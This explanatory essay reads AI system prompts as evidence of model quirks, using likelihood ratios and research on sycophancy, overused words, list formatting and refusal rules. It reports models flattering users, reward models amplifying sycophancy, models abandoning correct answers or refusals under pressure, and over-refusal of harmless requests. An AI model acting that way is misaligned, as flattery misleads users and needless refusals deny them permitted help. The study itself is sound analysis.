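
### Where rules come from

OpenAI confirmed that the goblin rule began with an observed fault. Developers rarely confirm this, but some rules are hard to explain any other way. In May 2025 Willison read an extracted copy of the Claude 4 prompt. Its search instructions included a rule that Claude should not thank the user for search results, because the results don't come from the user. Someone probably wrote this rule after seeing Claude make that mistake.

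Legal risk probably explains a long rule in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a prompt dated 1 September. The rule forbids Claude from reproducing song lyrics, poems, or passages from books and articles, even in part. CADE Project's *Music publishers sue Anthropic over use of copyrighted lyrics in AI training* reports that four days before that date, 35 publishers sued the company for copying their works to train Claude. Willison doubted that the timing was a coincidence.

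But that lawsuit can't be the reason Anthropic first forbade lyrics, because the extracted Claude 4 prompt had banned quoting them "in ANY form" 15 months earlier. Anthropic was already facing legal pressure by then, since Universal Music Group had sued it in 2023, according to Claims Journal's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over Songs Used in AI Training* (2026). The new suit may explain only why a longer version of the rule appeared in the core prompt. Some of the wording may also be older than the suit. The rule allows lyrics and poems first published before 1929, which was the public-domain limit in the United States during 2024 but had moved to 1931 by September 2026. The writer may also have chosen the earlier year to leave a margin.

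A legal rule can also reflect something the model did. The publishers claim that Claude can reproduce protected lyrics in its answers. The rule covers the last lines of a song, a melody written out note by note, and lines a person pastes in one at a time and describes as their own. These sound like tricks people had used to get around an earlier ban, but a careful lawyer or tester could also have thought of them.

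Some rules supply knowledge that the model may lack. The Claude 4 prompt stated that Donald Trump had won the 2024 US election and taken office on 20 January 2025. But the same prompt said Claude's knowledge was reliable up to the end of January 2025, so the model should have known both facts. Perhaps the training data contained too little about those last months. Willison suggested another reason, which is that models had learned over several years to rebut Trump's false claim that he won the 2020 election, and had become very good at it. On that reading, the rule partly corrects a trained tendency. The notice in the Opus 5 prompt about Anthropic suspending two models is a clearer case of missing knowledge, because it states that the events happened after the training data ended.

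Other rules describe the product. Claude can build small web applications, called artifacts, inside a chat. The extracted Claude 4 prompt forbids artifacts from using localStorage, a browser feature for saving data, because it doesn't work there. Using localStorage is ordinary coding practice, and the rule exists because of a limit in Anthropic's app. Rules can also reflect a company's preferences. nilenso found that the prompt for OpenAI's Codex forbids adding tests to a codebase that has none, while the prompt for Google's Gemini CLI asks for tests with every new feature or fix. The two companies may just disagree about what a good assistant does, or one model may have written too many tests and the other too few.

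A developer may also write a rule as a precaution. The Fable 5.1 prompt has Claude add an offer of help "out of an abundance of caution" when someone asks a factual question about suicide. Suicide is so serious that Anthropic would have good reason to include this instruction even if Claude had never mishandled such a question.

That sentence also shows how text carries over from one model's prompt to the next. It appears word for word in the prompt Anthropic published for Opus 4.7 in April 2026, so it can't have been written in response to anything Fable 5.1 did. Another line in both prompts sends people to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders because the helpline of another organization, NEDA, no longer works. The newer prompt corrects a small mistake in the alliance's name, so someone read the line and kept it, but they may not have checked whether the new model still needed it.

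### How much a rule should change a reader's mind

To judge a rule as evidence, a reader can estimate how likely the developer would be to write it if the quirk exists, and how likely if it doesn't. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(rule if the quirk exists) / P(rule if the quirk does not exist)

The ratio applies to odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

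odds after reading the rule = odds before reading it × likelihood ratio

The invented rule against ending answers with a proverb can serve as an example, with numbers that are also invented. Before seeing the rule, a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that training gave the assistant this habit, so the odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. The reader estimates that the developer would write the rule with a probability of 0.40 if the assistant has the habit and 0.05 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 8, so seeing the rule raises the odds to about 3.43, which is a probability of 3.43 / 4.43, or about 77 percent.

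Counting cases gives the same answer. In a group of 1,000 assistants, 300 would have the quirk and 700 would not. The developers would ban proverbs for 120 of the 300 and 35 of the 700. Of the 155 assistants with the ban, 120, or 77 percent, would have the quirk.

Now suppose the suspected quirk is that a model quotes song lyrics without being asked, and the reader again starts with a 30 percent estimate that the model has the quirk. A company worried about lawsuits would probably forbid lyrics whether or not its model did this. If the probability of finding the rule is 0.50 with the quirk and 0.40 without it, the ratio is only 1.25, and the rule raises the reader's estimate to 35 percent. A rule that a developer copied from an older prompt can be even weaker evidence. The table gives these results and two others, all starting from 30 percent.

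| Evidence (invented numbers) | Probability if the quirk exists | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | New probability of the quirk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow style ban present | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 77% |
| Legal rule present | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 35% |
| Rule copied from an older prompt | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 33% |
| Narrow style ban absent | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 21% |

The last row shows why a missing rule is weak evidence. In this example, the reader finds no ban for 180 of the 300 assistants with the quirk. The developers may not have noticed the quirk, may not mind it, or may be correcting it in training. The rule may also be in a part of the prompt that they don't publish. Most assistants without the quirk have no ban either, so a missing ban is likely in both cases. It would be informative if a developer wrote rules for nearly all its models' quirks. If it did so for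 95 percent of them, a missing ban would lower the probability of the quirk from 30 percent to about 2 percent.

The result depends heavily on how often developers write such a ban when the model doesn't have the quirk. If that probability is 0.20 instead of 0.05, the style ban raises the estimate to only 46 percent. The probability has to account for every other reason for the rule, including cases where another line of the prompt caused the behavior.

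The starting probability should be the reader's estimate before seeing the rule. Few people would have considered that an AI model might have a goblin habit, so their estimate might have been 1 percent. But hardly any developer would ban goblins without a reason. If the probability of the ban is 40 percent with the habit and 0.1 percent without it, the rule raises the estimate from 1 percent to 80 percent. A very odd rule can therefore be convincing evidence of a behavior that seemed unlikely at first.

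### Askell's test-first method

Some evidence about how developers write rules comes from Askell at Anthropic. In a post that Willison quoted, she recommends writing the tests first and then finding a prompt that passes them:

1. Write a set of messages for which the model's default response isn't what you want.
2. Find a system prompt that makes the model pass those tests.
3. Look for messages where the model misapplies the prompt, and correct the prompt.
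4. Add more tests and repeat.

A developer who follows this method starts from failures it has seen, so its rules should often correspond to something the model did. That supports a higher likelihood ratio, at least for rules about style. Anthropic also measures the effect of single sentences. According to documentation for Claude Fable 5.2 that Willison quoted in November 2026, adding a sentence telling the model that it owns and maintains a codebase raised the share of runs in which it merged repeated code from under 10 percent to about 75 percent.

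The same example shows that a tested instruction doesn't have to be a response to a quirk. Leaving duplicated code alone is a reasonable default when someone has asked for a small change, and the documentation recommends the instruction to people who want more. Askell's tests cover any default the developer doesn't want, such as a long answer where the app needs a short one. The developer may also have written the test messages to provoke a failure that is rare in ordinary use.

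Her third step adds another complication, because some text in a prompt is meant to correct problems that other text in the prompt caused. The Claude 4 prompt followed its election facts with an instruction not to mention them unless they were relevant. Willison explained that models tend to talk about whatever is in their system prompt. Anthropic would not have needed that instruction without the election facts.

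Askell was giving advice on writing prompts, not explaining how a particular rule came about. Her method probably doesn't cover text that lawyers requested, and it may not be how OpenAI or Cursor work. Based on her method, a good first guess is that an unexplained rule about style was written in response to an observed failure, but that guess is much weaker for a rule about copyright.

### Clues in the wording

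Narrow wording is one of the better clues to which of these origins a rule has. An instruction to be concise would suit almost any model, while the instruction not to thank users for search results describes a particular mistake. But narrow wording may also come from the law, as the year 1929 does in the lyrics rule, or from the way people use the product. Breunig points to a list of sensitive financial information in the extracted Fable 5.1 prompt. The newer version counts a person's salary as sensitive but not their rent or mortgage payments. He takes the extra detail as a hint about what people increasingly use Claude for, so it need not reflect a habit of the model.

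An exact phrase in a rule suggests that someone saw the model use it. The Fable 5.1 prompt requires Claude to state the answer after it finishes using tools, and adds that a sign-off such as "Done." is not a reply, probably because some replies had contained nothing else. A longer list of phrases is weaker evidence, because the developer may have added some to keep the model from substituting them for others, as Askell did with the words listed alongside "certainly". The reader can reasonably conclude that the model used at least one of the phrases, but not that it used all of them.

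Repetition often means that a problem mattered to the developer, but it doesn't show what kind of problem it was. The extracted Claude 4 prompt repeated its copyright warnings many times, and Willison counted three reminders that Claude is not a lawyer. Fear of lawsuits would explain this repetition as well as bad behavior by the model would. Readers also shouldn't count each copy of a rule as independent evidence. If one style ban has a likelihood ratio of 8, treating a second copy as independent would give a combined ratio of 64 and raise the estimate from 30 percent to 96 percent. But the developer may have repeated the rule for emphasis, or two employees may have added it separately, so the ratio for the second copy should be much closer to 1.

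Similar rules from different companies are stronger evidence of a quirk than a rule from one company. Breunig and nilenso found that the prompts for Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and the code editor Cursor all discourage unnecessary comments in code. They attribute this to the many comments in the code that models learn from. Several prompts also urge the model to use tools in parallel instead of one after another. They suspect that most training examples show one tool call at a time. They may be right in both cases, but programmers like clean code and fast tools, so companies could have written these rules without seeing an unusual fault in their models. Some companies may also have borrowed wording from competitors.

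Capital letters are a poor guide to how often a model misbehaved. Breunig and nilenso treat capitals, repetition and stern warnings as evidence that developers are "fighting the weights", and sometimes they are right. But the ban on localStorage also uses capitals, because using the feature would break the application. The child-safety rules for Fable 5.1 contain "NEVER", "MUST NOT" and "REFUSE", and a single failure to follow them could be terrible. In both cases, the capitals fit the seriousness of a mistake better than its frequency.

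A stated reason is helpful when it identifies where the rule came from, as with the disconnected helpline. More often it explains only why a behavior would be unwelcome. In the Claude 4 prompt, Anthropic advised against explaining a refusal because this "comes across as preachy and annoying". That sounds like a summary of complaints, but someone could also have written it after imagining how a user would feel. Cursor claims in its prompt that users love certain sizes of heading and find the largest ones overwhelming. nilenso guesses that Cursor learned this from user tests, usage data or feedback, but Cursor might instead have written the line to persuade the model to follow a house style.

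Reasons and other factual claims in a prompt can also be wrong. The extracted Claude 4 prompt listed the software libraries available to artifacts and stated that there were no others, but Willison knew that artifacts also supported Pyodide.

### nilenso's conjectures about coding agents

nilenso used clues like these to explain odd rules in the prompts of several coding agents, programs in which a model reads files, writes code and runs commands. Four of these conjectures, which nilenso calls unproven, show how much can depend on finding a rival explanation.

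Claude Code's prompt forbids the model from generating or guessing web addresses unless it is confident that they are for "helping the user with programming". nilenso infers from the rule's capital letters and its place at the top of the prompt that the model has a strong learned tendency to invent links. It suggests that the model may have learned that links make an answer look more credible. It also considers that the rule might be left over from before Claude Code could search the web.

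Language models do make up URLs, and the Fable 5.1 chat prompt has a related instruction to admit when Claude can't verify one. But the exception in the Claude Code rule fits the theory badly. A developer worried about false links would probably exempt URLs that the model is sure exist. This rule instead exempts URLs for programming, which suggests it was meant to prevent people from using a coding tool to produce links for something else. nilenso mentions safety as an obvious motive but gives it less weight because the prompt already contains other protections. The rule is modest evidence that the model invented links, and almost no evidence of what taught it to do so.

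**The misspelled apply_patch command.** The rule in Codex's prompt against "applypatch" and "apply-patch" is much stronger evidence of a real mistake, since there would be little reason to list two misspellings that never occurred. An August 2025 change to OpenAI's code, *feat: use the arg0 trick with apply_patch*, describes "applypatch" as an occasional misspelling and makes Codex accept it. Cursor's prompt contains a similar correction, which nilenso takes as a further sign that the problem comes from the model.

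None of this confirms nilenso's idea that the misspellings were older names for the tool during training. The same change contains another possible source for one of them. OpenAI named the code's folder "apply-patch", and the help message shown when the command receives no input uses that spelling in one of its two examples, so a model could copy it during a task. This doesn't explain "applypatch", but that spelling may have persisted if OpenAI's training environment accepted it, as this code does.

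Cursor's system prompt for its own model, Composer, includes a rule that Composer is not GPT, Grok, Gemini, Claude or "any publicly known language model". nilenso thinks this corrects a habit of open models, which sometimes call themselves GPT-4 because that name is so common in their training data. That is plausible, but a company might write such a rule to protect its brand even if the model never made the mistake. The last part of the rule also discourages Composer from naming any public model on which Cursor might have built it, which goes well beyond correcting a wrong name.

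Composer could also pick up the name Claude from earlier in the conversation. Cursor works with models from several companies, so if someone switches models partway through a chat, Composer could repeat an earlier message in which Claude gave its name. In its prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic addresses a similar problem in its own app by explaining that people can switch models during a conversation, so earlier messages that claim to come from a different model may be accurate. Because there are two such ordinary explanations for the rule, it should have a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

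**Saving files.** According to Codex's prompt, the user is working on the same computer, so the model doesn't need to tell them to "save the file" or copy code into one. A model had probably used that phrase, since the prompt quotes it. nilenso concludes that the model behaves as if it were still in ChatGPT, where people have to copy code out of the chat, and that this experience is deeply embedded in its weights.

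A simpler explanation is that the model lacked information. Its weights don't contain the fact that a particular user shares its files, and a human programmer sending code by email would also mention saving it. The prompt gives the missing fact first and then the practical conclusion that follows from it. If the fact alone stops the reminders, they had only reflected a sensible assumption. If they continue, nilenso's explanation becomes more likely.

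nilenso adds that it found this instruction only in Codex's prompt, and sees this as a sign that GPT models have a particularly strong tendency to behave as if they were in a chat. But other companies' models might give the same advice without their developers having written a rule about it.

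## What rules on flattery, wording, formatting and refusals show

A reader who wants to apply a likelihood ratio also needs a starting probability, and research can help supply one for common habits. Several teams have measured whether models flatter people or overuse certain words and lists, and some have looked for the cause in training. Their results show how common a habit is among models and how training could produce it, but they rarely cover the model whose prompt the reader has open. A rule in that model's prompt then adds evidence about the model itself.

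### Two explanations for Claude 4's ban on praise

The prompt for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 ended with a rule against flattery: Claude "never starts its response by saying a question or idea or observation was good", nor does it call one great, fascinating, profound or excellent. Willison thought the rule was there because language models naturally tend to be sycophantic, as ChatGPT had recently been. Breunig saw it as a response to a sycophantic version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had caused trouble about a month earlier. He thought it was too late for Anthropic to train against the behavior, so the company added a line to the prompt.

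Both explanations could be true. OpenAI's trouble may have led Anthropic to look for the same fault in Claude and find it, and Breunig classed the rule as a hotfix, which implies there was something to fix. The explanations conflict only if Anthropic wrote the rule purely as a precaution. One test is to send Claude 4 ordinary questions and ideas through the API, where the rule doesn't apply. It should often open with praise if Willison is right, but seldom if the rule was only a precaution. Anthropic's own test results from before the GPT-4o episode would also help settle the question, as would the date when somebody first proposed the rule.

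Older prompts give Willison's view some support. Willison (2024) quoted the July 2024 prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which contained the rule against "certainly" that Askell later explained and also banned "Great!" as an opening. So Anthropic was already correcting overenthusiastic openings nine months before OpenAI's trouble. The support is only partial because a model can write "Great!" to acknowledge a request without praising anyone's idea.

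Anthropic kept the flattery rule for Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, and added a long instruction to evaluate people's theories critically "rather than automatically agreeing or praising them". If Anthropic had only been reacting to a brief problem at a competitor, it would be unlikely to have expanded the rule three months later. It probably saw a continuing problem, though perhaps in chatbots generally and not in Claude. The prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 contain neither instruction. Anthropic may have fixed the fault in training, or the instructions may have been a precaution that no longer seemed necessary.

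### How often models praise too much

Most research on sycophancy measures agreement. But a model can agree with someone without praising them, or praise an idea and then reject it. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured praise itself. They scored the praise in each reply, estimated how much the user had earned, and counted only the difference:

excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

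How much praise a user's contribution warrants depends on how it compares with what one would expect from that person. A five-year-old deserves warm praise for solving a simple sum, but an engineer doesn't. The researchers fitted the formula to two of their own members' judgments of 1,000 replies.

By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised people excessively in 12.0 percent of its replies and GPT-5.4 in 15.1 percent. Two open models, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, did so in 29.0 and 32.3 percent. Claude's rate was 0.3 percent on chemistry questions but 41.9 percent on moral reasoning, so somebody who tested it only on factual questions would see almost no flattery. Adding "What do you think?" to the user's message raised Claude's rate from 10.0 to 13.9 percent.

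The models also praised people only slightly more when they had earned more praise. The researchers sorted GPT-5.4's conversations into ten groups by how much praise was warranted. From the lowest group to the highest, average warranted praise rose from 0.04 to 8.12, while the average praise GPT-5.4 gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87.

Assessing the replies is partly a matter of taste. Two schoolteachers who had no part in the project judged the same replies, and their agreement was 0.58, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Still, the results justify a fairly high starting probability that any current chat model flatters its users.

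They don't show what Claude 4 did in May 2025, and the ban on opening adjectives covers only a small part of what the researchers found. Most of the excess praise was for the content of the user's writing. In one example, Claude called a shallow moral argument "a strong, nuanced answer that most people would not arrive at naturally". A model could write that in its second sentence without breaking Anthropic's rule.

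### Whether training teaches flattery

The usual explanation is that human raters like to hear that they are right, so training on their choices teaches a model to agree. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked this in three datasets of human choices between pairs of answers. They identified the more agreeable answer in each pair, then subtracted the share of pairs in which raters preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one.

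| Dataset | More agreeable answer won | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer won | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers, collected by Anthropic) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by visitors to the site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

The margins were small, and often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact. The datasets disagreed about the cases that matter most, in which users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. There, Chatbot Arena favored agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment went against it by 2.3 points. Raters' taste for agreement therefore depends on who they are and what they think their job is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that rewarding even deserved agreement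 could cause trouble, because a model often rewarded for confirming true claims may learn to confirm claims whether or not they are true.

A weak preference in the data can also grow into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics for RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward signal imitates raters' choices. In their idealized version, training changes the probability of each answer as follows, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

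new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is how hard training pushes the model toward high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20 percent of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.4 higher than every correction (these numbers are invented). Agreement rises to 27 percent with β = 1, 45 percent with β = 3, and 65 percent with β = 5, although the raters' preference hasn't changed. If corrections score higher, a higher β makes agreement rarer.

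Shapira and colleagues then tested actual reward models, which are programs that learn from raters' choices to score new answers. For each question in which a user stated a false belief, they produced 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on questions where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest. Training with reward models can therefore make a model flatter users more on some topics and less on others.

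Reward signals can also come from language models, which developers increasingly use as judges and which appear to be more susceptible to flattery than people are. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of answers to 100 opinionated questions, with the answers in each pair differing mainly in how much they flattered the user. Their example of a flattering answer calls the question "insightful". People chose the flattering version about half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time. Four reward models trained on a large collection of preference data chose it no more often than people did.

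Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to test whether the instructions given to an automated judge could make the model more sycophantic. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make the judge favor sycophantic answers. For each value, they wrote one set of instructions that emphasized it and another that suppressed it. After 1,000 training steps, the models whose judge was told to emphasize the value agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. This effect is modest given that the researchers had selected the values to produce it. Values chosen at random sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it.

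Models show some deference before training rewards them for anything. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from freshly pretrained ones to those released to users. Every pretrained model already shifted toward a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when a user objected to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept it. The released models typically abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and between 6 and 52 percent of those they had held most firmly.

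That habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on raters' preferences. In the Tülu 3 family of models, preference training reduced it. Sycophancy may therefore originate before human raters' preferences are used in training, although Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and models much smaller than Claude.

These results support the claim that training can produce sycophantic agreement. The evidence that it can produce praise is weaker, because only the experiment with flattering answers comes close to testing that. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which agreement and praise had separate mechanisms inside a model, so results about one may not apply to the other. Claude 4's rule is reasonable evidence that Claude opened replies with praise, but it doesn't help much in identifying which part of training was responsible.

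### Overused words

The prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 also contains the rule against "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". It appears in English on Anthropic's French-language page *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026). The stated reason is that these words "come off as disingenuous", which doesn't show how often Claude used them or where it learned them.

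Research on praise by Vennemeyer and colleagues includes a small piece of outside evidence. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance" by calling the tension between two words in the sentence "genuinely interesting". One reply can't establish a rate, but it shows how a word like "genuinely" might irritate people, since here it emphasizes the sincerity of an unearned compliment.

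To establish overuse, a researcher has to compare the model's writing with human writing on the same subjects. The usual measure is an odds ratio. Suppose "genuinely" appears in 8 percent of a model's answers and in 1 percent of people's answers to the same questions. The odds are 0.08 / 0.92 for the model and 0.01 / 0.99 for people, so the ratio is about 8.6. A ratio of 1 would mean the model uses the word as often as people do.

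Researchers have done this for "delve", the best-known overused word of the early ChatGPT years. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues had OpenAI's models revise human-written texts, including scientific abstracts, and compared the word frequencies. The models favored much the same words whether they were told to polish, improve or clarify the text. The preferences were also similar across GPT models, which the researchers took as a sign that they came from OpenAI's general training process rather than from the training of one version.

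In the researchers' results, GPT-5, a model from August 2025, no longer overuses most of the signature words. Its odds ratio for "delve" in abstracts from the physics and computer science archive arXiv is about 0.7, which means it uses the word less than people do. A preference for a single word can fade within a few model generations, so a rule against "delve" in a prompt today would more likely be left over from an earlier model than a response to the current model's behavior.

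Comparing a model's revisions with human text on the same topic shows that the model overuses a word and that the topic isn't the reason, but not which stage of training was responsible. To find that out, researchers can compare a pretrained model with its post-trained version. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) reports tests of this kind with Meta's Llama, which suggested that RLHF might contribute to the overuse, perhaps because raters prefer answers containing certain words.

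Testing that idea requires pairs of texts that differ in little except the words. Juzek and Ward built theirs in four steps:

1. They compiled a list of 21 overused words.
2. For each of a set of scientific papers, they had a language model write a 100-word abstract that included four words from the list, chosen at random.
3. They had it write another abstract of the same paper while avoiding all 21 words and 21 others like them.
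4. They selected 30 pairs and asked people which abstract they preferred, with the left and right positions assigned at random.

Half of the pairs had "delve" in the first sentence of one abstract, so the researchers could separate reactions to that word from reactions to the rest. Even a clear preference in such an experiment would show only that raters' taste could be a cause, because the participants were not the people whose choices trained ChatGPT or Llama.

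OpenAI's investigation of goblins went further because the company could examine the reward signal it had used. With Askell's account of "certainly", there are now two cases in which a developer confirmed that a rule against particular words was a response to a habit from training. Developers have not confirmed this for any other kind of style rule. The two cases make it quite plausible that the "genuinely" rule is also a response to such a habit. Confirming that would require counting how often Opus 5 uses the word in its answers through the API.

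### Lists and bold text

The Claude 4 prompt limits lists in three places. Claude should avoid them in casual, emotional or advice-driven conversations. In reports, documents and explanations, "its prose should never include bullets, numbered lists, or excessive bolded text anywhere". Later the prompt repeats that lists don't suit casual conversation, even if Claude uses them for other tasks. Willison noticed the repetition ("yet another instruction not to use too many lists!"), but it adds little to the evidence that a single instruction would provide.

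The research on training is more direct for formatting than for praise. Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 single-sentence questions that people had asked on Chatbot Arena and produced pairs of answers that gave the same information, one as prose and one as a list. To keep other differences out, they had a model rewrite each answer as a list and then rewrite the list as prose, so both versions had gone through the same process. The four reward models scored the list higher 89.5 percent of the time. They scored longer answers higher than shorter ones 60.1 percent of the time, a much weaker bias, since 50 percent would mean no bias.

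The preference also appears in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 examples from the data used to train these reward models, when only one of the two answers had a list, raters chose that answer 65.5 percent of the time. A model that learns from such rewards will tend to produce lists, as will the models of any developer whose raters have similar tastes.

The preference for lists is less clearly a fault. When Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people the pairs of prose and list answers, they mostly preferred lists too. The reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in only about 15 percent of these cases, compared with more than half for jargon and vague language. The raters may have been right that lists suit factual questions.

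The researchers' attempt to remove the preference supports this. After they added training pairs that marked the answer with a list as the worse one, disagreement between the reward models' judgments and people's about lists rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent. The same method brought the models much closer to human judgment on jargon and vagueness.

This suggests why a developer might handle lists in a system prompt, since training the preference away would also remove lists where people want them. The Claude 4 rule covers chats, advice and finished documents, not the kind of questions used in the experiment. A model that learned to make lists when answering factual questions may also make them in a conversation about a breakup, much as the goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. Nobody has shown that Claude's lists arose this way, but each step has some support.

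The rule could also reflect a design preference. Some companies like an assistant that writes in paragraphs, and would ask for paragraphs even if the model used lists no more than a human writer does. By July 2026 Anthropic had relaxed its position, allowing Opus 5 to use lists when the content is "multifaceted enough that they help with clarity". Either the newer model overused lists less or the company had changed its mind. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not include bold text among the five features they tested, so their results support only the part of the rule about lists and, more weakly, Anthropic's requests for brevity.

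### Refusals in both directions

Rules about refusing are harder to interpret because the same prompt often contains opposing instructions. The Claude 4 prompt told Claude to assume that an ambiguous request was legal and legitimate, which Willison thought was meant to keep the model from being overly cautious. But the prompt also told Claude not to give people with questionable intentions the benefit of the doubt, and to refuse help with weapons and malicious code even if someone seemed to have a good reason. Willison thought that last phrase was meant to preempt jailbreaks, which are messages designed to talk a model out of its restrictions.

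The Opus 5 prompt has a similar pair. In a section of its own, Anthropic writes that Claude "defaults to helping" and declines only if it can point to a particular way in which its answer might do grave damage. A request doesn't meet that standard just because it is "edgy, hypothetical, playful, or uncomfortable". That list seems to describe harmless requests that earlier models had turned down.

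The rules on child safety contain the opposite instruction. If Claude notices that it is mentally reframing a request to make it appropriate, "that reframing is the signal to REFUSE". The next rule forbids Claude to add assumptions that make a request seem safer than it was, such as treating amorous language as platonic. Such a precise description suggests that someone at Anthropic had seen a model reinterpret a bad request as an innocent one. But the instruction applies only to child safety, where Anthropic could have written it purely as a precaution.

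The same model may refuse a novelist's question about poisons because the wording sounds dangerous, and then help with something harmful because the person described it as research. A single refusal rate would not distinguish these errors. A useful test needs one set of harmless requests that sound dangerous and another of harmful requests that sound innocent, with a separate error rate for each.

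Anthropic's prompt gives no rate of either kind for Opus 5. The nearest figure in it is for a different mechanism, the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 that send questions on some sensitive topics to Opus 5 instead. Anthropic says it tuned them conservatively, that they sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure includes justified triggers, so mistaken ones must be rarer. An unexpectedly cautious answer may also come from these safeguards, in which case it is not evidence about Fable 5's weights.

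The mathematics that Shapira and colleagues developed for sycophancy applies to any behavior that one can score, including refusal. If a reward signal scores refusals of harmless requests higher than helpful answers, training will make such refusals more common. A developer could check for this by generating both refusals and helpful answers to a set of harmless requests and comparing their average rewards. Shapira and colleagues made this comparison for agreement, so their experiment doesn't show how reward models would score refusals.

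One line about refusals does connect with measured behavior. Anthropic writes in its rules on weapons that an emotional appeal should not reverse "a correct earlier refusal". Yao and colleagues found that post-trained models often abandon a correct answer when a user merely objects. Giving up a refusal under pressure may be the same weakness. The evidence for this is weak, though, because answering a multiple-choice question is very different from declining to help build a weapon.

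Anthropic may have added the statement about helping by default to offset other parts of the prompt. The Opus 5 text contains long passages on refusing, including the advice that short replies are safer when a conversation feels "risky or off", and a model that reads them before every conversation may become too cautious. In that case, the caution would come from the instructions and not from training.

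### Which kind of rule predicts a quirk best

Rules against particular words are the best evidence of quirks from training, because the law, company policy and product limits are seldom the reason for them. Words are also easy to count, so a developer can be fairly sure that a model overuses one before writing a rule against it.

Formatting comes second and flattery third, though the two are close. Both habits are common among models, and a developer could plausibly write either kind of rule for reasons other than a quirk. It may simply dislike lists, or fear the bad publicity that flattery brought to a competitor. Formatting ranks higher because the experiments show that raters and reward models favor the formatting that the rule restricts. The evidence on training and flattery is mostly about agreement rather than praise, which is what the flattery rule covers.

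Most refusal rules are weak evidence of a quirk, because a responsible developer would write them for any model. A prompt may also contain rules against both too much caution and too little. A reader who suspects either problem can then find a rule to match, so neither rule is much evidence. An instruction that describes a very particular mistake, such as the one about amorous language, is stronger evidence than a general default toward helping.

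This ranking reflects how much a rule should change a reader's estimate that a model has a quirk, not how likely the quirk is after the change. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader is already 90 percent sure that a model overuses lists. A rule with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises that to 96 percent. If the same reader thought there was a 5 percent chance that the model overused "genuinely", a rule with a ratio of 20 would raise that to 51 percent. The reader should still consider the overuse of lists more likely, even though the rule about "genuinely" changed the estimate much more.

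## Comparing prompts across model versions

If a developer keeps its older system prompts online, a reader can find out when the developer added, reworded or removed a rule. This history can support or undermine a guess about why the developer wrote the rule. It can also mislead, since developers edit prompts for many reasons unrelated to a model's weights.

### Lining up the prompts

Anthropic's archive is the best place to compare system prompts across model versions because its prompts are dated. Some pages, such as *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), also have asterisks around the text that changed from one dated version to the next. Anthropic translates the page headings but leaves the prompts in English.

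Willison's public repository makes these comparisons easier. It has one file for each line of Claude models (Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) and another for each model version. Willison stores the files in Git, a program that records successive versions of a file, and gives each version the date of the original prompt. Anyone can then compare two versions on GitHub, which highlights the added and deleted words. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, automatically summarizes each change. Willison chose Luna partly for its price, but mainly because he doesn't trust Claude to summarize its own prompts, since their contents might affect its opinions.

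The summaries are useful for finding changes but can't replace the text of the prompts. Willison's job has Luna summarize only the most interesting changes, and Luna's five-point summary of the differences between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 leaves out the new rule against the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward".

Following only one line of models can also make an old rule look new. Willison noted that Anthropic had added an instruction to keep responses "focused, brief, and concise" to the Fable 5.1 prompt in September 2026. But the same instruction was already in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), a prompt from May. Sorting the prompts for all the models by date is safer. The developer may also have moved a rule within the prompt, so it is safer to search the full text of the other version before calling the rule new or deleted.

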